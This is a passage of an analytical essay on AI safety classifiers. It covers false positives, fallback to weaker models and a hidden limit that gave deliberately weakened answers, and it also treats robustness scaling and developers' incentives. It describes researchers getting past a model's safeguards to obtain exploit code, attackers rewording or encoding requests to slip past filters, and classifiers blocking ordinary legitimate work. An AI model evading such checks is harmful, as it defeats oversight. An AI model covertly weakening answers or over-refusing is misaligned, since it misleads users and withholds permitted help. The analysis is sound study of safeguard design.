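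Complaints began at once. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that customers and researchers were blocked on their first message, and names the research scientist Mike Famulare in its account. According to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, and said it would reduce the false positives as quickly as it could.

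### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

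Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same material. Several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work that the safety margin happened to cover.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, working closely with the government, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and, as with Redwood's injury filter, is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block the next attack. Government testers also examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

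The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for the increase, which matters because far more people write and debug code than look for vulnerabilities.

This was a poor tradeoff if judged only by the harm it prevented. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide scores 0, regardless of any other factor. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would presumably score at or near 0, and blocking it prevented almost no harm.

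But a missed attack can harm a developer even when it harms no one else. Fable 5 was off the market for more than two weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic doesn't say that the government demanded the new classifier, but after such a shutdown, flagging more programmers would seem a minor drawback. One purpose of a shared severity scale is to give governments an agreed standard for when to act. If the scale worked, developers would have less reason to widen their classifiers' safety margins in response to trivial findings.

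### Narrower safeguards in August and September

On August 7 Anthropic announced that, in its tests, a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had consulted internal and outside experts and rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. This approach resembles Li and Liu's remedy for injection filters.

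Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer fallbacks, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The effect of an 85% fall in biology fallbacks on a product's total fallbacks depends on biology's share of that total. If biology causes 60% of the fallbacks, the total falls by 51% (0.85 × 60%). If it causes 10%, as it might in a coding tool, the total falls by 8.5%, and a programmer might not have noticed any change.

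Programmers had to wait until September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also mentions an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August improvement, since Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card. Developers had complained about the interventions for months, and the founder of one routing company told Axios that the interventions were partly why his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

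The September change was partly one of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The system card nonetheless reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, and significantly fewer blocks on purely defensive coding. The wider margin and the drop in false positives could both be true if the classifier became more accurate and gave fewer harmless requests scores high enough to be blocked. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

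Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, and directs organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for Mythos. In June Anthropic had called the broad biology block temporary. Five months later the block was narrower, but Anthropic still kept separate versions for the public and for vetted users.

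### How many blocks were mistakes

A fall in fallbacks doesn't show how many were mistakes, but it does limit the possibilities. Suppose the August update reduced 1,000 biology fallbacks to 150 on the same traffic. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at most 150 of the 1,000 were justified and at least 85% were unnecessary. If fewer than 85% were unnecessary, the new classifier must be letting through some requests it should block. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of mistaken blocks before or after the change.

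The announcement also has no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. How many more requests it misses than before depends on how Anthropic reduced false positives. In the earlier bell-curve example, either a higher threshold or a better classifier could cut false positives by about 85%. The higher threshold would let through about seven times as many harmful requests, while the better classifier would let through no more than before. Anthropic says its classifier became better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, but the 85% figure alone is consistent with either explanation.

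There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score in a test of how many harmful examples they flag. In another test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and go back and try again when blocked, and Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These results suggest that narrowing the safeguards did not make serious misuse much easier, at least by the methods Anthropic tested. The 60% figure is harder to interpret because some of the requests that now get through are source-code searches that Anthropic used to block deliberately. The fall therefore combines corrected mistakes with a decision to accept more risk.

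The system card also reports how often Anthropic's models refused sensitive but harmless test requests in seven languages. These figures are not false positive rates for users, though they look similar.

| Model | Refused through the API | Refused on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers used with the deployed models, so the rates measure only the model's own refusals. Fable 5 could therefore score almost perfectly while its classifiers diverted nearly every biology question. Jordan found a similar gap between Opus 5's own refusals and its classifier's blocks.

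### What the safeguards take away

The most direct comparison comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out through the command line. The subjects Anthropic lists include computational biology, physics simulation and engineering design, but not cybersecurity.

| Version | With Fable's safeguards | With Mythos's safeguards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
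| 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 points |

Both scores in each pair come from the same model, so the difference between them should come from the safeguards and chance. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly zero to ten points for the difference in version 5.1. Taken alone, the smaller difference for version 5 could easily be chance. But both differences are in the same direction, and the best single estimate for version 5.1 is a loss of about 8% of the tasks the model could otherwise do.

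The size of the loss depends on how many tasks trigger the safeguards and how badly those tasks then go:

points lost = share of tasks affected × (Mythos's success rate on them − Fable's success rate on them).

If Fable 5.1 failed every affected task, and those tasks were otherwise of average difficulty, the safeguards would need to affect only about 8% of the 66 tasks, or five or six. If it instead did as well on them as Opus 5 does on the whole benchmark, which is 52.3%, the safeguards would need to affect 59%, which seems far too many for a test of this kind. Fable 5.1 probably did very badly on a few tasks, which would mean that fallback softened the loss less than Anthropic's description suggests. If a long task depends on one difficult step, a weaker model can fail the whole task by failing that step.

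Terminal-Bench is the only test in the system card's capabilities summary with separate scores for the two versions. The others have one score for both, so a loss wouldn't show up in them.

In cybersecurity, the loss is intentional and almost complete. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards are meant to keep that ability from the public, which includes penetration testers as well as criminals.

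The evidence for biology is only indirect. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. At launch, Fable 5 users who asked for such hypotheses would usually have received an answer from Opus 4.8. The comparisons don't measure how much better the preferred hypotheses were, so they can't be used to estimate how much research was lost, but they suggest that biologists noticed the difference.

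Fallback also made Fable 5.1's results slightly worse on several measures in Anthropic's behavioural tests, because the fallback models were less well aligned with the company's intentions. Anthropic notes that those models are less able to help with serious harm.

### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard for requests about developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. According to the system card passage quoted in *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well, rather than refuse them or hand them to another model. Anthropic could weaken the answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, or adding a small set of separately trained weights.

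Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests could have received a deliberately weakened answer. If they were large customers who sent 1%, the share would be about 3%.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from a small developer's side. Ready had trained his own ranking model for a travel app. This is ordinary work now but might have looked like advanced research five years earlier. If Claude gave him bad advice, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was impossible, or a hidden limit had taken effect. Several researchers objected more strongly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work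 on an AI scientist, pointed out that it would also affect people building AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible. Its spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

A visible safeguard may need to block more than a hidden one because attackers learn from each block that a particular wording failed, and can keep changing the request until it succeeds. The automated attacker in Anthropic's own tests works this way. In the earlier formula, this feedback increases d, the amount by which an attacker can lower a request's score, so the margin has to grow to match. Someone who receives a plausible but weakened answer may not realise that there is anything to get around, so a hidden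 limit can use a narrower margin and affect fewer people.

But a hidden limit is worse for the people it does affect. A user who sees a block can reword the request, use another model or complain, and complaints help the developer find mistakes. A user who doesn't know about the limit may build a product on bad advice. Hidden limits are also harder for outside researchers to measure. The MMLU testers could count blocks automatically because each one produced an error message, whereas a hidden limit would appear only as lower accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, a tester would need to ask the limited model and an unlimited version about 290 questions each, and most testers can't use the unlimited version.

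By September Anthropic was handling requests about AI research much like requests about biology. In its tests of Fable 5.1, requests that triggered the AI research classifier went to Opus 5.

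## Whether the costs shrink as models, data and computing grow

Anthropic's weapons classifiers wrongly blocked fewer people in 2026 than in 2025 and used far less computing, but a few months later Fable 5 blocked almost all of biology. The effect of growth on false positives and computing overhead depends on what is growing. A larger classifier usually makes fewer mistakes, and so does one of the same size with more or better training data. A more capable chat model behind the classifier reduces the classifier's share of total computing, but it can also increase how much the classifier has to block.

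### Why robust models may have to be large

Fitting n training examples means solving n equations, and a model with about n adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, can usually do it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes many more. A smooth model's output changes little when its input changes little, which is roughly what resistance to small alterations requires. The usual measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If the model has p parameters and each input consists of d numbers, then

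Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd / p).

Suppose d is 100. A model with n parameters has a constant of at least about 10, so for some inputs an attacker needs only a tenth of the change needed if the constant were 1. The developer needs 100n parameters to lower the constant to about 1.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It keeps a smooth function's output close to its average on nearly all inputs, so the function rarely reaches both +1 and −1. For d-dimensional inputs, the probability that a particular function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Choosing among N functions multiplies that probability by at most N. With p parameters, ln N is roughly p, so a match is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p). The bound is nearly tight, because placing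 a small bump of the right height at each training example produces a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real images in a discussion they call highly speculative. Images have far fewer independent features than pixels, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing hardened networks had 0.1 to 1 billion.

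The law applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels justifies. A developer can stop training before that point, so the law doesn't determine how much clean accuracy a small hardened model must lose. The law also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for general distributions, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends the law to the loss functions common in classification. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that training a small model to imitate a large robust one doesn't avoid the law's requirement.

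### What scaling does for image classifiers

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 hardened classifiers on CIFAR-10. They grouped the classifiers by the computing used in training and fitted a curve to the best one in each group:

robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × computing^0.01.

By this formula, ten times as much computing raises robust accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. Raising it from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much, but the exponent is rounded, so the true multiple could differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to computing.

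The curve is a poor guide to what other methods can achieve. The team's best classifier reached 60.1%, when others had already reached 71%. When the team copied a published recipe, it got 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%. It also used at most a million synthetic images, while other researchers had used up to 50 million. Adding synthetic data had made the team's results improve faster as computing grew.

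Bartoldson and colleagues therefore varied the number of training images, D, and their quality, as well as the number of parameters, N. Their main formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

A larger model reduces the first term, and more data reduces the second. E remains no matter how large the model and dataset become, although better synthetic images lower it.

According to the formula, the previous best classifier was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training budget, a model of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, about a point higher than the earlier model of 267 million, and needed less than a third of the computing at each use. Developers can make models smaller still if they train them for longer. Halving a model from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the computing needed to train it to the same loss. The extra training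 would be well worthwhile for a safety classifier that reads every exchange, because a smaller model needs less computing each time it runs.

Robustness and clean accuracy rose together in Bartoldson and colleagues' work. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 93.1% clean accuracy for the 79-million-parameter model. But the team estimated that matching human robustness would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect images, up to a billion times as many as its best model had used. It also predicted that robust accuracy would not exceed about 90%, partly because some attacks make an image's original label wrong.

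Hardened classifiers still lose accuracy on clean images, but less than they used to. According to Bunzel, hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers published in 2020 averaged 84.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.2% for those from 2023 and 91.4% for those from 2024. The best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. The closest hardened system, 4.3 points behind, combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

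These trends mix the effects of size, data and design. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train an ordinary and a hardened classifier at each of several sizes on the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula can't show whether the cost of robustness shrinks with size, because its loss combines errors on clean and attacked images.

Two other studies found diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* kept training computation constant and found that doubling the data added about 5% to certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every allowed attack. The gains on handwritten digits shrank as accuracy approached its limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters cut attack success by about 13 percentage points. That average includes random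 changes, masks and corrupted photographs, so it isn't comparable with the worst-case attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Attack against defence in text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The models ranged from 7.6 million to billions of parameters. Most of the attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of a text, and the strongest attacks used the model's gradients to choose those tokens.

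Larger models without hardening were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one.

The team then ran adversarial training in rounds, mixing attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing in total because each round required more.

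Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved during this training, so there was little loss for a larger model to reduce. The type of attack may explain this, since a classifier can learn to ignore a meaningless string without starting to flag words that honest users need. On the hard task of judging harmlessness, ordinary errors were a bigger problem than any effect of hardening, and a 1,500-fold increase in model size raised the lowest clean accuracy only from 59% to 69%.

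Howe and colleagues also compared what each side gains from more computing. If D is the computing spent on adversarial training and A is the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, their results for spam roughly follow

A = k × D^s,

with s below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.7, doubling D would multiply A by only 1.6. An attacker who also doubled their computing would therefore succeed more often than before. For a model of fixed size, attack gains more than defence.

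Larger models had a higher k, so attackers needed more computing against the same amount of defensive training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and part of the attacker's extra computing comes from running a larger model at every attempt. On a public service, the developer runs the model, so attackers may not have to supply all of that computing themselves. But attackers there usually can't see the gradients. The defender's training also protects every text, while A is the computing needed to attack one.

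The robustness didn't always carry over to new attacks. When the attackers put the string most of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but some small ones stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found a similar limit for image-and-text models. Extra computing at the time of use made them more robust mainly when the attacked inputs stayed close to their training data.

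### False alarms by classifier size

A larger safety classifier can flag more harmless requests simply because its threshold is stricter. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 appears to flag 60% of the harmless requests in one legal test, compared with 43% for the 1-billion version. Without the share of harmful requests each version caught, this is weak evidence that the larger size caused the additional false positives.

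*Beyond the Prompt* compared three classifiers that use the same model's internal activations: a simple linear one and two larger neural networks. At their chosen thresholds, the larger ones stopped more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. These differences depended partly on the thresholds. When they were reset so that all three classifiers refused 15.6% of XSTest prompts, the linear one protected nearly as well, with attacks succeeding 3.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% and 3.0% for the neural networks.

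Sharma and colleagues trained full language models of five sizes as classifiers on the same data and compared them with false positives held fixed. The larger ones consistently caught more attacks. More training data and more kinds of rewording generally helped too. This is indirect evidence that larger classifiers can block fewer harmless requests, because a developer could raise a larger classifier's threshold until it caught only as many attacks as a smaller one.

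More data helps only if the examples are good and the classifier can use them. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on every attack that their automated system counted as a success, the classifiers refused too much. The researchers had to discard attacks that hadn't actually obtained an answer to the forbidden question. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data.

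Larger classifiers are also somewhat harder to fool with misleading cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) inserted phrases such as an apology or "I cannot" into exchanges, which can lead a classifier to treat harmful content as safe. In three families of classifier, the smaller version was 6% to 7% more vulnerable on average than one roughly ten times its size, a modest gap for such a large difference in computing.

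A classifier's training can also matter a great deal. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and found very different balances between false positives and false negatives. The ShieldGemma models flagged far too much in every setting, although ShieldGemma had flagged nothing in NotInject, a test of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. A low false positive rate on one test evidently doesn't carry over to another, whatever the classifier's size.

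### When the guarded model outgrows its filter

A filter of fixed size takes up a smaller part of the computing bill as the model it guards grows. If both process each token once, and computing per token is proportional to the number of parameters, then

overhead = filter parameters / guarded model parameters.

In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a 4-billion-parameter filter adds 15% computing overhead to a 27-billion-parameter model. The table extends this example to larger models under three assumptions about the filter.

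| Guarded model | Filter stays the same size | Filter grows with the square root | Filter grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 270 billion | 1.5% | 4.7% | 15% |
| 2.7 trillion | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |

A filter's overhead can fall as a percentage even as the amount of computing it uses rises. In the square-root column, the percentage drops to a tenth of its original level while the filter becomes ten times as large.

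A filter may have to grow with the model it guards, because it must recognise what that model can understand and write. If the model can follow a request in an elaborate code that the filter can't read, the filter can't distinguish the exchange from a harmless puzzle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, there are settings in which no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It does not show that ordinary users' conversations resemble those settings.

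At present, disguising a request or response often makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the response. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Since guessing would score 25%, the attacks removed about 85% and 50% of the model's advantage over guessing. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so attackers could use more elaborate disguises and still get useful answers. *TRACE* found that existing safety classifiers were already vulnerable to requests in simple codes.

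A probe that reads the guarded model's activations could avoid much of this problem, because if the model has decoded a request, its activations may contain some trace of the meaning. This approach is consistent with Ball and colleagues' view that an AI system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' example would add only about 0.0007% to the computing of the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe may still miss kinds of misuse that its labelled training examples don't cover.

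A cascade also limits the added computing if the filter has to grow, because most traffic never reaches it. The overhead therefore seems likely to stay manageable, provided that the first stage flags the exchanges that need a closer look.

### A better classifier with more to block

False alarms depend on the length of the list of forbidden subjects as well as on the classifier's accuracy. If sᵢ is the share of harmless requests on subject i and fᵢ is the share of those that the classifier blocks, then

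overall false alarm rate = Σ sᵢ × fᵢ.

Suppose a new classifier makes half as many mistakes about chemical weapons, but the model it guards has become good enough at two other subjects that the developer starts screening for those too. The figures below are invented.

| Subject | Share of harmless requests | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 0.5% | 4% | 2% |
| Advanced biology | 1% | 0% | 30% |
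| Software exploits | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Overall false alarm rate | | 0.02% | 0.51% |

The classifier has improved on its original subject, but harmless users now face about 25 times as many blocks. In a rough real-world example, Sharma and colleagues' improved method wrongly blocked several times as much traffic when it covered the full range of weapons as when it covered only chemical ones.

Within a subject already on the list, greater capability can also justify blocking requests that are less likely to be harmful. Under the earlier rule, a developer should block a request when its chance of being harmful exceeds roughly N/H, where N is the nuisance of a false alarm and H is the damage from a missed attack. If a new model doubles N because its answers are more useful, but multiplies H by ten, the threshold falls from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. The classifier then has to improve to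 keep false alarms from increasing.

The list of blocked subjects doesn't have to grow forever. Blocking an ability does little good once other models offer it freely, which Anthropic recognises in its treatment of easily found software flaws. If developers add four subjects a year and each stays on the list for eighteen months, the list settles at six. It would be longer if the leading laboratories progressed faster, or shorter if others copied them sooner. Some subjects, such as nerve agents, will presumably stay on it permanently.

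The costs of guarding against a fixed list of dangers can fall even as the costs of guarding the newest models rise, because those models add dangers to the list. A developer that releases less capable models may get most of the benefit of better classifiers, since it has fewer new dangers to cover. For a developer at the frontier, whether costs fall depends on whether classifiers improve faster than the list grows, and the available measurements don't show which is faster.

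### Telling better classifiers from changed rules

When a developer changes its rules and its classifier together, readers can't tell from one before-and-after figure which change reduced the blocks. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks has this problem. Measuring all four combinations of old and new rules and classifiers would help separate the effects. The figures in this invented example are the share of harmless biology requests blocked.

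| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old training method | 10% | 6% |
| New training method | 4% | 1.5% |

The block rate fell from 10% to 1.5%, a drop of 8.5 points, or 85%. The new training method alone would have cut it by 6 points, and the new rules alone by 4. These add up to more than 8.5 because some requests would have got through after either change. A developer should therefore publish all four block rates (10% with neither change, 4% with the new method, 6% with the new rules and 1.5% with both) rather than a single split of the drop between the two changes. This is practical for classifiers trained from written rules, because the developer can train the new kind of classifier on the old rules.

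The comparison needs the same requests throughout, with each model's threshold set to catch the same share of attacks, including attacks written after training. Someone other than the developer should decide which requests are harmless. Otherwise, the developer could reclassify false positives as correct blocks by declaring a subject off limits. Results for each subject would show whether a lower average false positive rate came from better decisions or from a change in what users asked.

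The test should also count the classifier's blocks separately from the chat model's own refusals, because a new chat model that refuses more or less often can change the total even if the classifier stays the same. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept the safeguard, models, test prompts and judge the same across three settings. The safeguard produced none of the refusals credited to it in one setting, 41% to 45% in another and 99% in the third.

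Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four weapons classifiers comes closest to holding the list fixed, although the traffic came from different models. In that comparison, scale and engineering reduced computing overhead much more than they reduced the share of requests blocked.

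## Whether developers will pay for very high reliability

Better engineering has made hardened classifiers much cheaper to run, but they still block legitimate work, and developers have to decide how much of this blocking to accept. AI safety researchers call the extra cost of a safer system the *alignment tax*. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) described it as the cost of insisting on AI systems aligned with human values.

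LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to choose the unsafe one. At the maximum tax, making a system safe removes all its usefulness, so the only choices are an unsafe system or none. Real systems probably fall in between. Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. One is to reduce it, as Anthropic did when it replaced a large classifier with a probe. The other is to get developers to accept it, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* says could mean persuading them one at a time or helping them act together.

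### A decision rule for one company

A company that cares only about money should add a safeguard when

s × A > L + C.

Here A is the harm the safeguard prevents in an average year, and s is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear, for example through lawsuits. L is the profit lost when annoyed customers leave, and C is the cost of computing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $50 billion and that its model, without a filter, has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A filter that prevented the disaster would avert an average of $500 million of harm a year. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would bear at most a tenth of that harm, or an average of $50 million a year. If the filter costs the company $150 million a year in lost profit and $50 million a year in computing, the company is better off without it.

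Society is better off with the filter. If the people whose requests it blocks lose $100 million worth of help, the total cost to society is $150 million, well below $500 million. That total doesn't include all of the company's lost profit, because much of that profit goes to competitors.

The table shows what could change the company's decision, in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Company's own losses averted | Lost profit | Computing | Net gain |
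|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 150 | 50 | −150 |
| Computing cut by 90% | 50 | 150 | 5 | −105 |
| Computing cut and most customers kept | 50 | 30 | 5 | +15 |
| Starting case, with a risk of government suspension | 250 | 150 | 50 | +50 |

In the last row, the filter also lowers the yearly chance of a suspension by two percentage points, and a suspension would cost the company $10 billion. Cheaper computing alone makes little difference in this example because most of the cost is lost business.

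The same gap between company and society affects how reliable a developer makes its filter. Suppose the developer can harden the filter in stages, and each stage costs $20 million a year and cuts the share of attacks missed to a tenth of its previous level. Assume also that harm is proportional to the number of attacks missed.

| Attacks missed | Further harm averted | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
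| From 100% to 10% | $450 million | $45 million |
| From 10% to 1% | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| From 1% to 0.1% | $4.5 million | $0.45 million |

Society gains from the first two stages but the company gains only from the first, so the company stops at a filter that misses 10% of attacks, even though society would be better off with one that misses 1%. The later stages may be worth more than the table shows, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to get past the filter only once.

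A larger disaster wouldn't increase the company's financial incentive to pay for the filter. If the damage were $50 trillion instead of $500 billion, the filter would be worth a hundred times as much to society, but the company could still lose only its own $50 billion. The formula leaves out any concern the people who run the company may have about harm it would never have to pay for.

### Customers notice blocks, not averted attacks

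The clearest evidence of lost business comes from Joseph Perla, the routing-company founder, who told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude. This is one founder's account, without figures, and a routing company benefits when customers want to switch between models. It is still what the rule predicts, since customers who can switch easily should be the first to leave.

Anthropic treated the complaints as a commercial matter. *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the September release as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The company also cut the cost of typical workloads by an estimated 25% at the same time, so even if customers stayed, it would be hard to know whether the looser safeguards were the reason.

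Safeguards can also lower the test scores that customers use to compare models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic acknowledges that the interventions probably lowered its results. An equally capable rival with weaker safeguards would look better on these tests.

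Within twelve weeks of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had eased its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. This is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it looks, because the company had planned to start cautiously and better classifiers accounted for some of the easing. Its decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities is stronger evidence, because customers had been asking for fewer blocks.

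Customers see every false alarm, such as when a filter stops a programmer's work halfway, but they almost never see the attacks a filter stops, such as one that would have caused a power cut. Market pressure therefore favors looser filters, and a developer that relied on customer feedback alone would keep loosening its filter until something went wrong.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Strong safeguards prevent less harm when a rival's are weak, because attackers can switch models too. Suppose a competitor of the invented company releases an equally capable model without a filter, and four fifths of attackers would move to it if the first company blocked them. The first company's filter would then prevent $100 million of harm a year but cost society $150 million, so dropping it seems reasonable.

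But if both companies used filters, they would prevent $500 million of harm for $300 million. Each company can correctly believe that its own filter would achieve little while the other has none, so neither uses one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, provides for this situation. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if it

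- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives much the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

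The third condition would stop two companies with the same clause from taking turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But the least careful developer sets the minimum, and if that developer has no safeguards, almost any filter is more protective. The first condition also becomes easier to meet as rivals become less careful, because a second unguarded model adds less risk than the first.

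Rivals can also affect how OpenAI judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't repeat the requirement for a public acknowledgement in this case. Taking rivals' models into account may be sensible, because blocking help that is freely available elsewhere prevents little harm, but it allows safeguards to be loosened gradually in a way outsiders would find hard to notice.

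The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still linked to the 2025 version, and the company's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

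New laws may make it harder to relax safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, though OpenAI itself judges what level is acceptable. This framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

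### Models that anyone can run without a filter

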